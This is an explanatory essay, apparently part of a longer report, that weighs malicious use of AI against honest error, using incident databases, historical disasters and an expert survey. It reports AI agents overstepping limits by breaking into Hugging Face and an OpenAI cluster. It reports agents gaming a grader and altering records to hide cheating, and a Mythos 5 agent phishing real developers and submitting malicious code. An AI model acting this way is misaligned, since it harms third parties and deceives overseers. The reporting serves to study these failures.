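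By then, most of the agents had already got the right answers by cheating. But they had read the test's published paper and code, and concluded that the grader would also check whether they had found each answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days because of a false belief, and gained nothing in their scores. The case involved a bad measure, a missing fact, and at least some agents knowingly crossing a limit.

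Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI began investigating only on July 19, after its own security alert. By then agents had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI connected the incident to Hugging Face on July 20 and disclosed the connection on July 21. It found no effect on its customers' data.

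METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page independent analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. That period covers the attack on Hugging Face but not the training in May and June, so outsiders have had less chance to check OpenAI's account of where the behaviour came from.

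### The UK AI Security Institute's test

A second case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government laboratory that tests advanced models. On July 28, 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes these to AI agents that took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity test. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters to find out the most they could do.

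eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* gives AISI's count as 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about one run in twelve. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, software whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. The Record reports that the agent also created fake online personas and sent phishing emails to real developers, without any person telling it to. The developer who received the code refused it, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

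Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI did not know at first when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional scenario. In October 2026 AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. If Mythos 5 thought the developer was fictional, it lacked a fact, as Claude may have in Anthropic's simulations. One way to test this explanation is to tell the model that the developer is real and see whether the attacks stop.

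If a model kept attacking just as often after being told that the target was a real person, that would be strong evidence against the idea that it simply didn't know. It wouldn't rule the idea out, because a model that has seen many artificial tests may not believe that the target is real.

Asking a model separately whether such an attack would be harmful is a weaker test, because the model could answer correctly and still not consider the harm while working on a task. People can similarly know a rule and fail to think of it under pressure.

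### Machine intent or poor engineering?

The first explanations of the Hugging Face attack made the agents sound diligent and unaware of what they were doing. In late July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI had not known it was hacking and was just completing a task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI had also said that its models were only trying to solve the test.

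The chain-of-thought extracts that OpenAI released a month later undermine the claim that the agents didn't know, at least for the agents that wrote down their doubts. But Carreira's point still holds that an agent can go past a limit it recognises without wanting to damage anything, much as a late courier may drive through a red light without wanting to hit anyone.

There is plenty of evidence of poor engineering. According to Cyber Daily, AISI acknowledged that it had set up its tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more creative and transgressive methods. Its testers also had not told the models to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access). AISI explained that it had not been clear until then that models with alignment training needed this instruction. OpenAI had rewarded agents during training for probing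 systems they should have left alone. In a preliminary experiment after the incident, it found that using the instructions and software from its public products could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same test.

*Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained*, a comment from the University of Surrey, traces the fault to how companies develop AI. It argues that they are building, at breakneck speed, vast systems that they understand poorly in both theory and practice, and that any agreement to slow down should require independent scrutiny of how they train models.

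Still, a bad test doesn't explain everything the models did. AISI saw signs of new and potentially deceptive behaviour of unexpected severity. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own records to hide the cheating from the automated grader, and stated this purpose openly in their reasoning, but it found little sign that they tried to fool human reviewers. In simulations that AISI reported in September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this general kind more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

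Changing the test setup and changing the model each make a difference, so neither side of the dispute can have the full explanation. The two explanations also conflict less than they seem to. If training rewards an agent for getting round obstacles, bad engineering is the reason the agent later decides to get round one. There is fairly strong evidence that some agents recognised a limit and crossed it. There is much less reason to think that they had lasting aims of their own, such as the pursuit of power that some researchers expect from misaligned systems, because they were trying to get the answers to a test.

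### When people act on a wrong answer

An AI system can also cause serious trouble without acting itself. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to intercept the ship.

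The report began when an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which officers treated like any other. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board and that aircraft were already in the air. Officials called off the operation shortly before it was due to begin, after they looked at the report more closely and found that AI had helped produce it.

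One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". CNN's sources are anonymous, the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. Without knowing the cargo, outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot misread a document, lacked a fact or made something up. How close the two countries came to fighting is also a matter of opinion, since a boarding might not have led to war.

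The human part of the failure is clearer. The analyst's second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first, because it put a doubtful guess into a format that officers had learned to trust. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that officials told CNN there is no single standard for checking AI-generated information and that analysts are under pressure to work faster. Several sources also thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. The article also mentions that chatbots had made things up elsewhere in the intelligence community. If commanders knew that, letting an unchecked answer get so far looks more like negligence than an honest mistake.

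Research on chatbot users suggests that the analyst was not unusual. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at Wharton business school found that users spend less and less time checking a language model's results and rely on its judgement even when they know it is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that chatbots' flattery gives users a false sense of confidence.

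These habits weaken the most common safeguard, which is having a person approve the AI system's output. Suppose a reviewer catches nine errors in ten when reading closely, but reads closely only half the time and otherwise approves everything. Then 55 errors in every 100 get through. A better model may make this worse for a while, because a reviewer who almost never finds an error has less reason to read closely.

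Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports CNN's conclusion that people making major decisions on false information are a more immediate danger than AI going out of control. The near seizure is a good example of that danger, but it was a single incident, and it happened within months of AI agents breaking into real companies on their own initiative, so it can't show which danger is more immediate.

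### Is ordinary safety engineering enough?

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, by which they mean harm large enough to significantly damage humanity. Their main reason is that mistakes involve no adversary, so standard practices such as testing can drastically reduce the risk. These practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and the researchers expect them to work about as well on AI mistakes. They admit that the human record looks good partly because they count only harm on this scale as severe.

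They suggest four ways to reduce the risk further. Developers can make AI systems more capable, so that the systems make fewer mistakes, and can keep them out of situations with extreme stakes. Developers can also add shields, which check that an action is safe before it takes effect. Finally, they can release a system in stages and fix problems before more people depend on it.

Shah and colleagues define a mistake as a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm the system did not know about. This covers misread requests and missing facts. The Hugging Face attack would mostly count as misalignment instead, as would many cases in which a system exploits a badly chosen score. So would the Mythos 5 attack, if the model knew that its targets were real. Shah and colleagues' argument that mistakes are less likely to be severe therefore does not show that honest instructions rarely lead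 to disaster.

Even for mistakes in this narrow sense, testing has limits. If a system completes three million independent trials without a failure, its developers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in a million uses. That confidence is justified only if the trials resemble the way people will use the system. AI agents are valuable largely because people can give them tasks that nobody has tried before, and the trials may reveal very little about those tasks. Shields have a similar weakness. A shield that checks the power grid's lines against an outdated maintenance record will approve the overload the agent proposes.

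People can accept less failure when the stakes are higher. A system that fails once in a million uses, on average, has a 63% chance of failing at least once in its first million. That record would be excellent for a shop's customer service but could be intolerable for a system that warns of missile launches. Shah and colleagues recommend keeping AI out of such high-stakes settings. However, according to Ynetnews, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aimed to make AI tools available to roughly three million military and civilian staff, at every level of secrecy. Safety engineers don't usually decide where AI is used.

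AI errors are least comparable to human mistakes when many copies of one system do the same job. A thousand human operators seldom make the same mistake at the same time because their habits and training differ, but a thousand copies of one model may well do so. In July, two of OpenAI's agents separately gained the same control over the machine running their sandboxes, and most of the agents came to share the false belief about the grader. That belief spread partly through messages, so it isn't a clear example of copies making the same mistake independently, but people will often use agents that can talk to each other.

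Releasing a system in stages helps if a fault shared by every copy shows up early. A fault that appears once in 10,000 uses should appear about ten times in a first stage of 100,000 uses, which is enough for an attentive developer to notice. But a fault that appears only in a banking panic or a war will probably stay hidden through every stage and then affect all the copies at once.

Shared faults also make AI systems less effective at checking each other. If two reviewers each miss one error in 100 and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one error in 10,000. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses exactly the same errors, the pair still misses one in 100. A different model or a human expert can restore some of that protection, as long as the expert reads the work.

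## Which has caused more recorded harm so far?

Malicious use is now the most common kind of AI incident in the main public collections, though all the unintended kinds together may be about as numerous. The collections can't be used to determine which side has caused greater financial losses or more deaths, because they count events and draw most of them from press reports.

### Sorting incidents by intent

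The AI Incident Database builds its entries from news coverage and merges reports about the same event. A language model earlier sorted 988 of its entries, classing 560 as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as neither. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* presents a newer tracker that covers 1,600 entries, about half of which are classed as intentional. According to the initiative, the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Over the same years, fraud's share grew, while the share of incidents in which a system failed at its task shrank.

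The label "intentional" also covers harm that someone expected but did not want. In the older set, 416 incidents were labeled intentional, but only 283 incidents fell under "malicious actors and misuse". At least 133 of the intentional ones, nearly a third, therefore fell into other categories, such as privacy or discrimination. For example, a company could knowingly scrape personal data to train a model without wishing anyone ill. The current figure of about half probably overstates malice for the same reason. That figure also depends on how a language model classifies news reports. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the initiative has not yet completed a systematic validation study.

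Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, is a plausible cause of the shift towards malice. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) sorted 499 incidents involving this technology by hand. Malicious use contributed to 198 of them, more than any other cause. Hallucination, in which a system states something false as fact, contributed to 56. An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI had found that most harms were not malicious. Li and colleagues think both results are right, because generative AI does harm differently. Face-recognition systems often hurt people by making mistakes, but people can use a voice-cloning program to do harm even when it works as intended.

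In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) writes for TIME that press reports of malicious actors using AI have grown eightfold since 2022. By October 2025, the database already held more incidents for that year than for all of 2024. Some of this growth reflects heavier coverage of AI. The OECD, whose own monitor gathers AI incidents from the news, notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

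The database added 109 entries from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, groups the later batch by theme. Scams and impersonation are the largest group with 27 entries, followed by political influence operations with 25. Another 19 concern false citations and similar errors in court filings, journalism and official documents, and 18 concern robots, vehicles and other machines.

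Atherton, who edits the database, warns against treating the size of these groups as a measure of how often such incidents happen. He noticed reports of faked media around Kosovo's election and searched the local press for earlier cases, so 14 of the 25 political entries come from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. If he had researched hospital software that quarter instead, for example, errors could have been the largest group.

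### The study of 9,001 incidents

A larger collection reduces the influence of any one editor. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the AI Incident Database with a similar hand-edited collection and the OECD's monitor. The monitor lists about 17,000 "incidents and hazards", some of which hurt nobody, such as a recent study in which AI agents in a simulated world invented their own shorthand. The paper kept only events in which an AI system had contributed to actual harm. After merging duplicates, it had 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026.

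Malicious actors and misuse are by far the largest category, accounting for 3,828 of these incidents, or 43%. Failures and limitations of AI systems account for 13%. The other 44% covers discrimination, privacy, misinformation and several smaller categories, which include many harms that nobody intended.

The study's categories also don't cleanly separate malice from error. Under its coding rules, a single political fake by an unidentified maker counts as false information, although someone probably made it to deceive, and an attack on an AI system counts as a security problem. Both rules make malice look rarer than it is. However, the malicious category includes the use of AI in weapons, even though a soldier following lawful orders is not a criminal.

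The coders also recorded whether somebody had used each system as intended or misused it. That label comes closer to separating malice from honest error, but it isn't the same distinction, because a secret police force may use surveillance software as its maker intended, and a worried parent may misuse a general chatbot to diagnose a child. Allmendinger and colleagues present their results by type of risk instead, but they have released the misuse labels with the data, so other researchers can count them.

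The study also shows that the choice of sample can reverse the answer. Its main purpose was to compare incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Only 1,901 incidents involved a company with suitable filings before and after the event. Malicious use falls from 43% of the full collection to 8% of this smaller group, and system failures rise from 13% to 30%. Many malicious incidents drop out because nobody knows whose AI the culprit used. The records contain no name for the company or other organisation behind the AI in 1,706 of the 3,828 cases. A study limited to companies listed on American stock exchanges would therefore find failures nearly four times as common as malice.

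### A worked reading of RiskNet

The largest collection is much less selective. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, used software to search hundreds of millions of news items in English and Chinese. They found 264,776 reports of specific AI incidents and grouped them into 54,386 clusters, each meant to represent one event. A language model then labelled every cluster. These were the five most frequent labels:

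| Label | Share | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 19.78% | Error |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 18.16% | Malice |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 11.75% | Malice |
| False or misleading information | 11.08% | Error |
| Security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | 9.09% | Malice |

Adding these percentages can count an incident more than once, because an incident can carry several labels. The totals are 39.0% for malice and 30.9% for error, a difference of about eight points. If a thief tricked a bank's chatbot into transferring money, for example, the case would count twice for malice, as a fraud and as an attack on an AI system, and once for error, because the chatbot wasn't robust.

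If the percentages are shares of incidents, the share with at least one malice label could range from 18.2% (if the three labels overlap as much as possible) to 39.0% (if they never overlap). For error, the range is 19.8% to 30.9%. These ranges overlap, so the published figures don't establish which share is larger.

The labels also mix causes. An army's AI-guided missile that hits the wrong building could go under weapons, although the deaths were a mistake. A product that its maker shipped with a known fault could go under lack of robustness, although negligence describes it better. False information may also have started with someone's lie.

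RiskNet has a separate label for intent, but the model that assigned it matched the experts' answers only 78% of the time in testing. If 60% of incidents were intentional and the model was equally likely to be wrong in either direction, the labels would show about 56%, which is close to the true share. If all its mistakes were intentional harms labeled as unintentional, the labels would show 38%, and unintentional harm would wrongly appear more common. The model scored only 0.54 out of 1 on F1, a stricter measure that drops when a model handles one of the labels badly, which suggests that its mistakes were lopsided.

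Even the number of incidents is uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues tested their grouping method on 351 known incidents, it produced 476 clusters, so it must have split some events. Heavily covered events are probably the most likely to be split, since the method adds a report to a cluster only if it matches every report already there. The counts also depend on the mix of sources, and about two-thirds of the incident reports came from a commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating their counts as describing media coverage. Read that way, RiskNet mainly shows that journalists write a lot about both hacking and unreliable AI.

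### How large were the harms?

A count gives every entry the same weight, however much harm it involved. One entry in the database's latest batch concerns a man in Indore, India, who lost about $2,000 to a scam that used a cloned voice. Another concerns a platform that scam networks reportedly used and that was linked to $75 million in proceeds.

Official statistics measure money better, but they seldom isolate AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $16.6 billion in losses for 2024, most of it from fraud. That total covers all internet crime, and many victims don't know whether the person who deceived them used AI. It is better treated as a rough upper limit on the AI-related losses reported to the center than as an estimate of them. One large event can also outweigh many smaller ones. The Binance theft of October 2026, in which AI played only a small part, was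 more than a third as large as the center's total for 2024.

Comparable totals for errors are harder to find. No agency collects complaints from people whose AI agent deleted their files, and much of what they lose has no market price. Atherton's spring roundup includes the case of an agent that allegedly deleted 15 years of family photographs while organising a desktop.

Recorded deaths don't clearly show whether malice or error has done more harm. The same database includes an allegation that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a mass shooting at Florida State University, which would be malicious use if true. Another entry concerns a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI-enabled targeting system reportedly played a part. The strike was deliberate, but unless the people who ordered it meant to hit a school, the children died because of an error that the label "intentional"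 would hide.

One of the largest possible death tolls in the record comes from an honest error. In February 2023, Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones reportedly underestimated the first of the major earthquakes in southern Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. More than 50,000 people died in Turkey. If proper warnings would have saved one in a hundred of them, the error led to more than 500 deaths. Nobody knows the true number, and one can argue that the system failed to help people rather than harming them.

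Governments have also caused widespread harm through automated decisions that were not meant to hurt innocent people. From 2015 to 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt checked people's welfare claims against their annual income, averaged evenly over the year. Someone who had worked for six months and then claimed benefits for six would wrongly appear to have earned income while on benefits. The government demanded at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people, with no legal right to the money. Officials went ahead despite early internal legal advice against the method, so negligence is a fairer description than honest error. The scheme used simple arithmetic, and people disagree about whether to call it AI. The Dutch tax authority did use a self-learning model to choose some childcare benefit claims for inspection. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents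 as fraudsters, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Such cases add very little to a count of incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues follow the AI Incident Database in treating a continuing episode as one incident, so a scheme that harms 400,000 people over four years counts the same as one fake video of a celebrity selling skin cream. Large scams can be undercounted in the same way. For example, one entry covers an investment fraud that ran across 15,500 web domains. But newspapers often report scams one victim at a time, and each victim's story can become a separate entry.

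Severity ratings are meant to correct for this. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, an older and much smaller set of ratings, human annotators judged 65 incidents negligible or minor, 12 moderate and six severe. If most incidents are minor, the balance of harm depends on a few severe ones, and six are too few to compare malice with error. The MIT tracker scores many more incidents, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and lets users filter the severe ones by intent. But it scores injury, financial loss and violations of rights separately, and there is no agreed way to compare different kinds of harm, such as a month in jail and a lost pension.

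### What never reaches the record

Press coverage probably over-represents malice. Li and colleagues expect journalists to over-report sensational harms that the public easily understands, such as deepfake impersonation. Badly cleaned training data, unlike a scam, involves no villain and no victim who wants money back, and they expect faults of that kind to be under-reported.

People also correct errors without reporting them. An accountant who notices that a chatbot has invented a tax rule fixes the figure and moves on, and has a further reason to keep quiet if using a chatbot wasn't allowed. Errors in court filings are more likely to become public, because opposing lawyers check each other's citations and judges punish false ones openly. That may be why legal filings appear so often in the database, even though professions whose mistakes are less visible could be making just as many.

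In their filings to the American regulator, companies reported only 33 (1.7%) of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to them. This is not strong evidence of concealment, because the filings exist to inform investors, and one misleading answer from a search engine makes no difference to the finances of a company the size of Google's owner. A company may also have told the people affected directly. Still, the public learns about most incidents from someone other than the company responsible.

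Some biases work the other way and hide malicious uses of AI. The most successful covert crimes, such as undetected spying, never appear in a database. Fraud victims usually know they have lost money but may not realise that the voice on the phone was synthetic. More than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer, as Booth reports, often because nobody finds out which tool a scammer used. But people can also wrongly blame AI for an ordinary con, which is why Atherton's entries often use the word "purportedly".

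The answer could depend on the size of the reporting bias. In the study of 9,001 incidents, malicious use outnumbers system failures by 3.3 to 1. If malicious incidents are 3.3 times as likely as failures to reach the press, the two are equally common in reality, and if the ratio is any higher, failures are more common. A ratio of that size is plausible, since a large theft is more newsworthy than a corrected spreadsheet, but none of these collections measures it.

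Public health officials face a similar problem, because many sick people never see a doctor. They can test a random sample of the population to estimate how many cases the clinics missed. Simon Mylius, who helped build the MIT tracker, told Booth that he is working with the AI Incident Database on methods borrowed from disease surveillance. To apply the same approach to AI, researchers might inspect a random sample of agents' logs, or ask a random sample of people whether and how AI has harmed them. Either method could count harms that journalists never heard about.

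## What do other technologies and expert forecasts say about catastrophes?

Even a perfect count of past AI incidents would be little help in estimating the risk of disasters that happen once in a generation. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. Ten years without a catastrophe are also compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a yearly chance as high as 26%. People who want to compare malice and error as causes of catastrophes therefore look at older technologies, which have longer records, or ask experts for estimates.

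### The ordinary toll

The World Health Organization estimates that injuries kill about 4.4 million people a year. About 3.16 million of these deaths are unintentional, from causes such as road crashes, falls and drowning. Another 1.25 million are from violence, including suicide. Suicide accounts for about one in six injury deaths, homicide for one in ten, and war for about one in sixty, though war's share varies a lot from year to year. Excluding suicide, violence kills roughly half a million people a year, about a sixth as many as accidents.

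For most of aviation's history, accidents killed far more people than sabotage did. The deadliest accident, a collision between two jumbo jets on a Tenerife runway in 1977, killed 583. Engineers and regulators learned from each crash, and fatal accidents became so rare that deliberate acts can now account for most of a year's deaths. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted 136 accident deaths in 2015. It excluded another 374 deaths that it attributed to deliberate acts, which occurred when a Germanwings co-pilot flew his airliner into the Alps and a suspected bomb destroyed a Metrojet airliner over Egypt.

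The Germanwings co-pilot had locked the captain out of the cockpit. Airlines had reinforced cockpit doors to keep out attackers after the hijackings of September 11, 2001, and the door protected the co-pilot while he crashed the plane. The 2001 hijackers killed 2,977 people, about five times as many as died in Tenerife, and most of the victims were on the ground. An airliner can also hit a city by accident, but a hijacker can deliberately aim for the tallest buildings.

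### The extremes

In biology, the best-known cases suggest that error is at least as dangerous as malice. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. By one former official's account, workers had removed a clogged filter and not replaced it. The leak was an accident, but the laboratory was producing the anthrax as a weapon, so the deaths also depended on a plan to do harm.

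Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with money and trained scientists, tried to kill people with anthrax in 1993. Its members sprayed the bacteria from the roof of a Tokyo building, but they had grown a strain used in vaccines, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. They did more harm with sarin, a nerve agent, which killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American news organisations and two senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory. He died before any trial, and a panel of scientists later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle the matter. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider who already had the skills and materials that Aum's members lacked.

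Of two larger cases, one was deliberate and the other was probably an accident. During the Second World War, the Japanese army spread plague and other diseases in China, killing many thousands of people. In 1977, an influenza strain reappeared that was almost identical to one from around 1950. Viruses change constantly as they spread, so this one had probably been kept in a freezer since then and escaped through a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. By one estimate, it killed about 700,000 people.

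The United States killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people when it dropped nuclear weapons on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. No country has ever set off a nuclear explosion in a populated place by accident, but there have been close calls. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps to detonation. In 1983 a Soviet warning system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one.

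As an illustration, if there had been ten such episodes, each with a 5% chance of ending in disaster, the world would still have had about a 60% chance of getting through all ten. The absence of an accidental nuclear war is therefore weak evidence that the risk was small. Such a war would also be hard to classify as malice or error, because officers who launched missiles in response to a false alarm would have meant to kill millions of people, but only because of a mistake.

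States have carried out the largest deliberate killings. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews. In Rwanda in 1994, extremists in and around the government organised the killing of at least 500,000 people in about a hundred days. The worst industrial accidents have killed far fewer people. The gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984 killed at least 3,800 people and perhaps more than 15,000. The failure of the Banqiao dam and others nearby in China in 1975 killed tens of thousands, or well over 100,000 by some estimates that include deaths from the hunger and disease that followed.

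There is good evidence that accidents cause most of the ordinary toll. The claim that intent dominates the extremes has a very large exception, the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961. Most estimates put the deaths between 15 and 45 million. The government took grain from the countryside on the basis of greatly inflated harvest reports, and officials who admitted to shortages risked punishment. Historians disagree about how much Mao Zedong knew and when, but the famine began as a plan to make China richer. Under the sorting test it would count as negligence or recklessness, though few deliberate killings have reached its scale. Many of the worst cases, deliberate or not, involved governments that nobody at home could stop.

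### Bioterror or bioerror

The astronomer Martin Rees once bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an inadvertent release with the same effect as an attack, so the bet covered both malice and error. Rees, who had been writing about the dangers of biotechnology since 2002, placed the bet on a website called Long Bets. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who had written two books on the historical decline of violence, poverty and disease, took it in 2017. The stake was $400, with the winnings going to charity. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an article the two men wrote together, describes the bet.

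Pinker agreed with Rees that wars and pandemics have a "thick tail", meaning that extreme events are unlikely but not astronomically so. He thought people still overrate such events, partly because pessimists seem responsible and optimists seem complacent. He also argued that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a small fraction of those who do have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a superbug. Complex plots tend to fail through mishaps, incompetence, defection or surveillance.

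Rees replied that averages are misleading when one event can outweigh all the others, much as a single crash can wipe out years of steady stock market gains. Making a nuclear weapon takes large, conspicuous equipment, whereas biotechnology uses small equipment that also has peaceful uses. He doubted that governments could enforce rules on biotechnology worldwide any better than they enforce drug or tax laws. He worried most about a lone expert who believed there were too many people and did not care who died.

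Then Covid-19 passed the threshold many times over. The WHO estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than normal. But Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. But the two men agreed that they could not dismiss a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so they put off settling the bet. By June they thought it might never be settled, because of the scientific uncertainty and the Chinese authorities' secrecy.

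The science writer Matt Ridley predicted that Rees would probably have to pay, but thought this would be the wrong result. The dispute about the virus's origin has continued. Science-Based Medicine, a website that criticises dubious medical claims, maintained in March 2026 that a natural origin was much more likely than a leak. In a draft that challenges the evidence for an origin at Wuhan's seafood market, Weissman (2026) points out that the WHO never had access to patient samples from the city, so it could not check for earlier cases itself.

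The origin of COVID-19 is uncertain, so anyone who compares malice with error in biology has to leave out the largest recent event or guess its cause. If the virus came from a laboratory, an error killed more people than almost any deliberate act in history, and the case for worrying mainly about malice in biology becomes much weaker. If it came from an animal, the pandemic has no bearing on the comparison.

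### Where the analogy with AI fails

Pinker's argument about rare villains amounts to multiplying the share of people who want to cause mass death by the share who have the skills to do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first share is one in a million, the second is one in 100,000, and the two traits are unrelated. A world of eight billion people then contains 0.08 people with both, so probably none. If AI raised the share with the skills to one in 1,000, there would be eight. The historical record reflects the older, smaller share. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no sign of such a large increase, but it covered only novices using mid-2025 models.

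Deliberate killing on the largest scale has also needed many participants. The organisers of the Rwandan genocide relied on militias, local officials and ordinary neighbours. Most of what Pinker expects to derail a plot, especially defection, depends on human accomplices. AI agents can replace some accomplices, so past failures like Aum Shinrikyo's may lead people to underestimate the danger from future attackers.

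The record of accidents could mislead in the same direction. A dam fails in one valley and a chemical plant leaks in one city, whereas copies of an AI model can fail in thousands of places at once. Aviation became safe over several decades, as investigators recovered wreckage and manufacturers fixed designs that stayed in service for years. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a lesson from one model may not apply to the next. But a company can withdraw or correct a faulty model within hours.

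The greatest difference between AI and older technologies is that the older ones offer no real precedent for misalignment. The anthrax that leaked at Sverdlovsk, for example, could not try to escape. Comparing crashes with hijackings therefore leaves out AI agents that recognise a limit and cross it, as some did in July 2026. Counting such cases as accidents leads people to expect that ordinary safety engineering will handle them, and counting them as attacks leads people to expect that they will resemble terrorism, but history supports neither assumption.

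### What 272 experts expected

The most detailed recent attempt to compare these dangers directly is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's anonymous responses. The study recruited 272 people from 37 countries, including academics, policy advisers and a few employees of leading AI companies. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place in September, October and November 2025.

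The researchers asked experts about 24 kinds of risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The experts did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations take no new measures against AI risks, and again for a scenario in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

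In the study, catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or similarly grave damage that is harder to count, such as a global collapse of democracy. If several types of harm were possible, experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study. The Binance theft would have counted as "severe", the next level down. It would take about sixteen thefts of that size to reach the $100 billion threshold.

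These are the average estimates for the five risks that the panel expected to be most severe overall:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
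| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Neither misalignment nor lack of capability or robustness, the category closest to an AI system's honest errors, was among the five. The panel's estimate for misalignment fell by eight percentage points to 9% with pragmatic measures, which implies about 17% without them. Even with the new measures, the panel gave lack of capability or robustness at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, as it did for all 24 risks. One panel member expected stress testing, fail-safe design and human oversight to reduce most of the harm from unreliable AI to "minor or substantial". Shah and colleagues make a similar argument about mistakes.

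Experts appear to have rated malicious use as more likely to cause a catastrophe than either misalignment or error. The weapons and cyberattacks category is the clearest case of malice in the table, although it also includes armies that use autonomous weapons. Experts gave the false information category, which covers AI systems that inadvertently mislead people, a little over half the chance of catastrophe that they gave weapons and cyberattacks. A near disaster like the mistaken intelligence report about a Chinese ship would fit the false information category well.

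The expert panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation, because the catastrophes are probably correlated and nobody asked the panel about the combined chance. For instance, a race between companies might lead to a cyberattack that also destroys trust in banks, and experts on three different risks would then have counted the same event.

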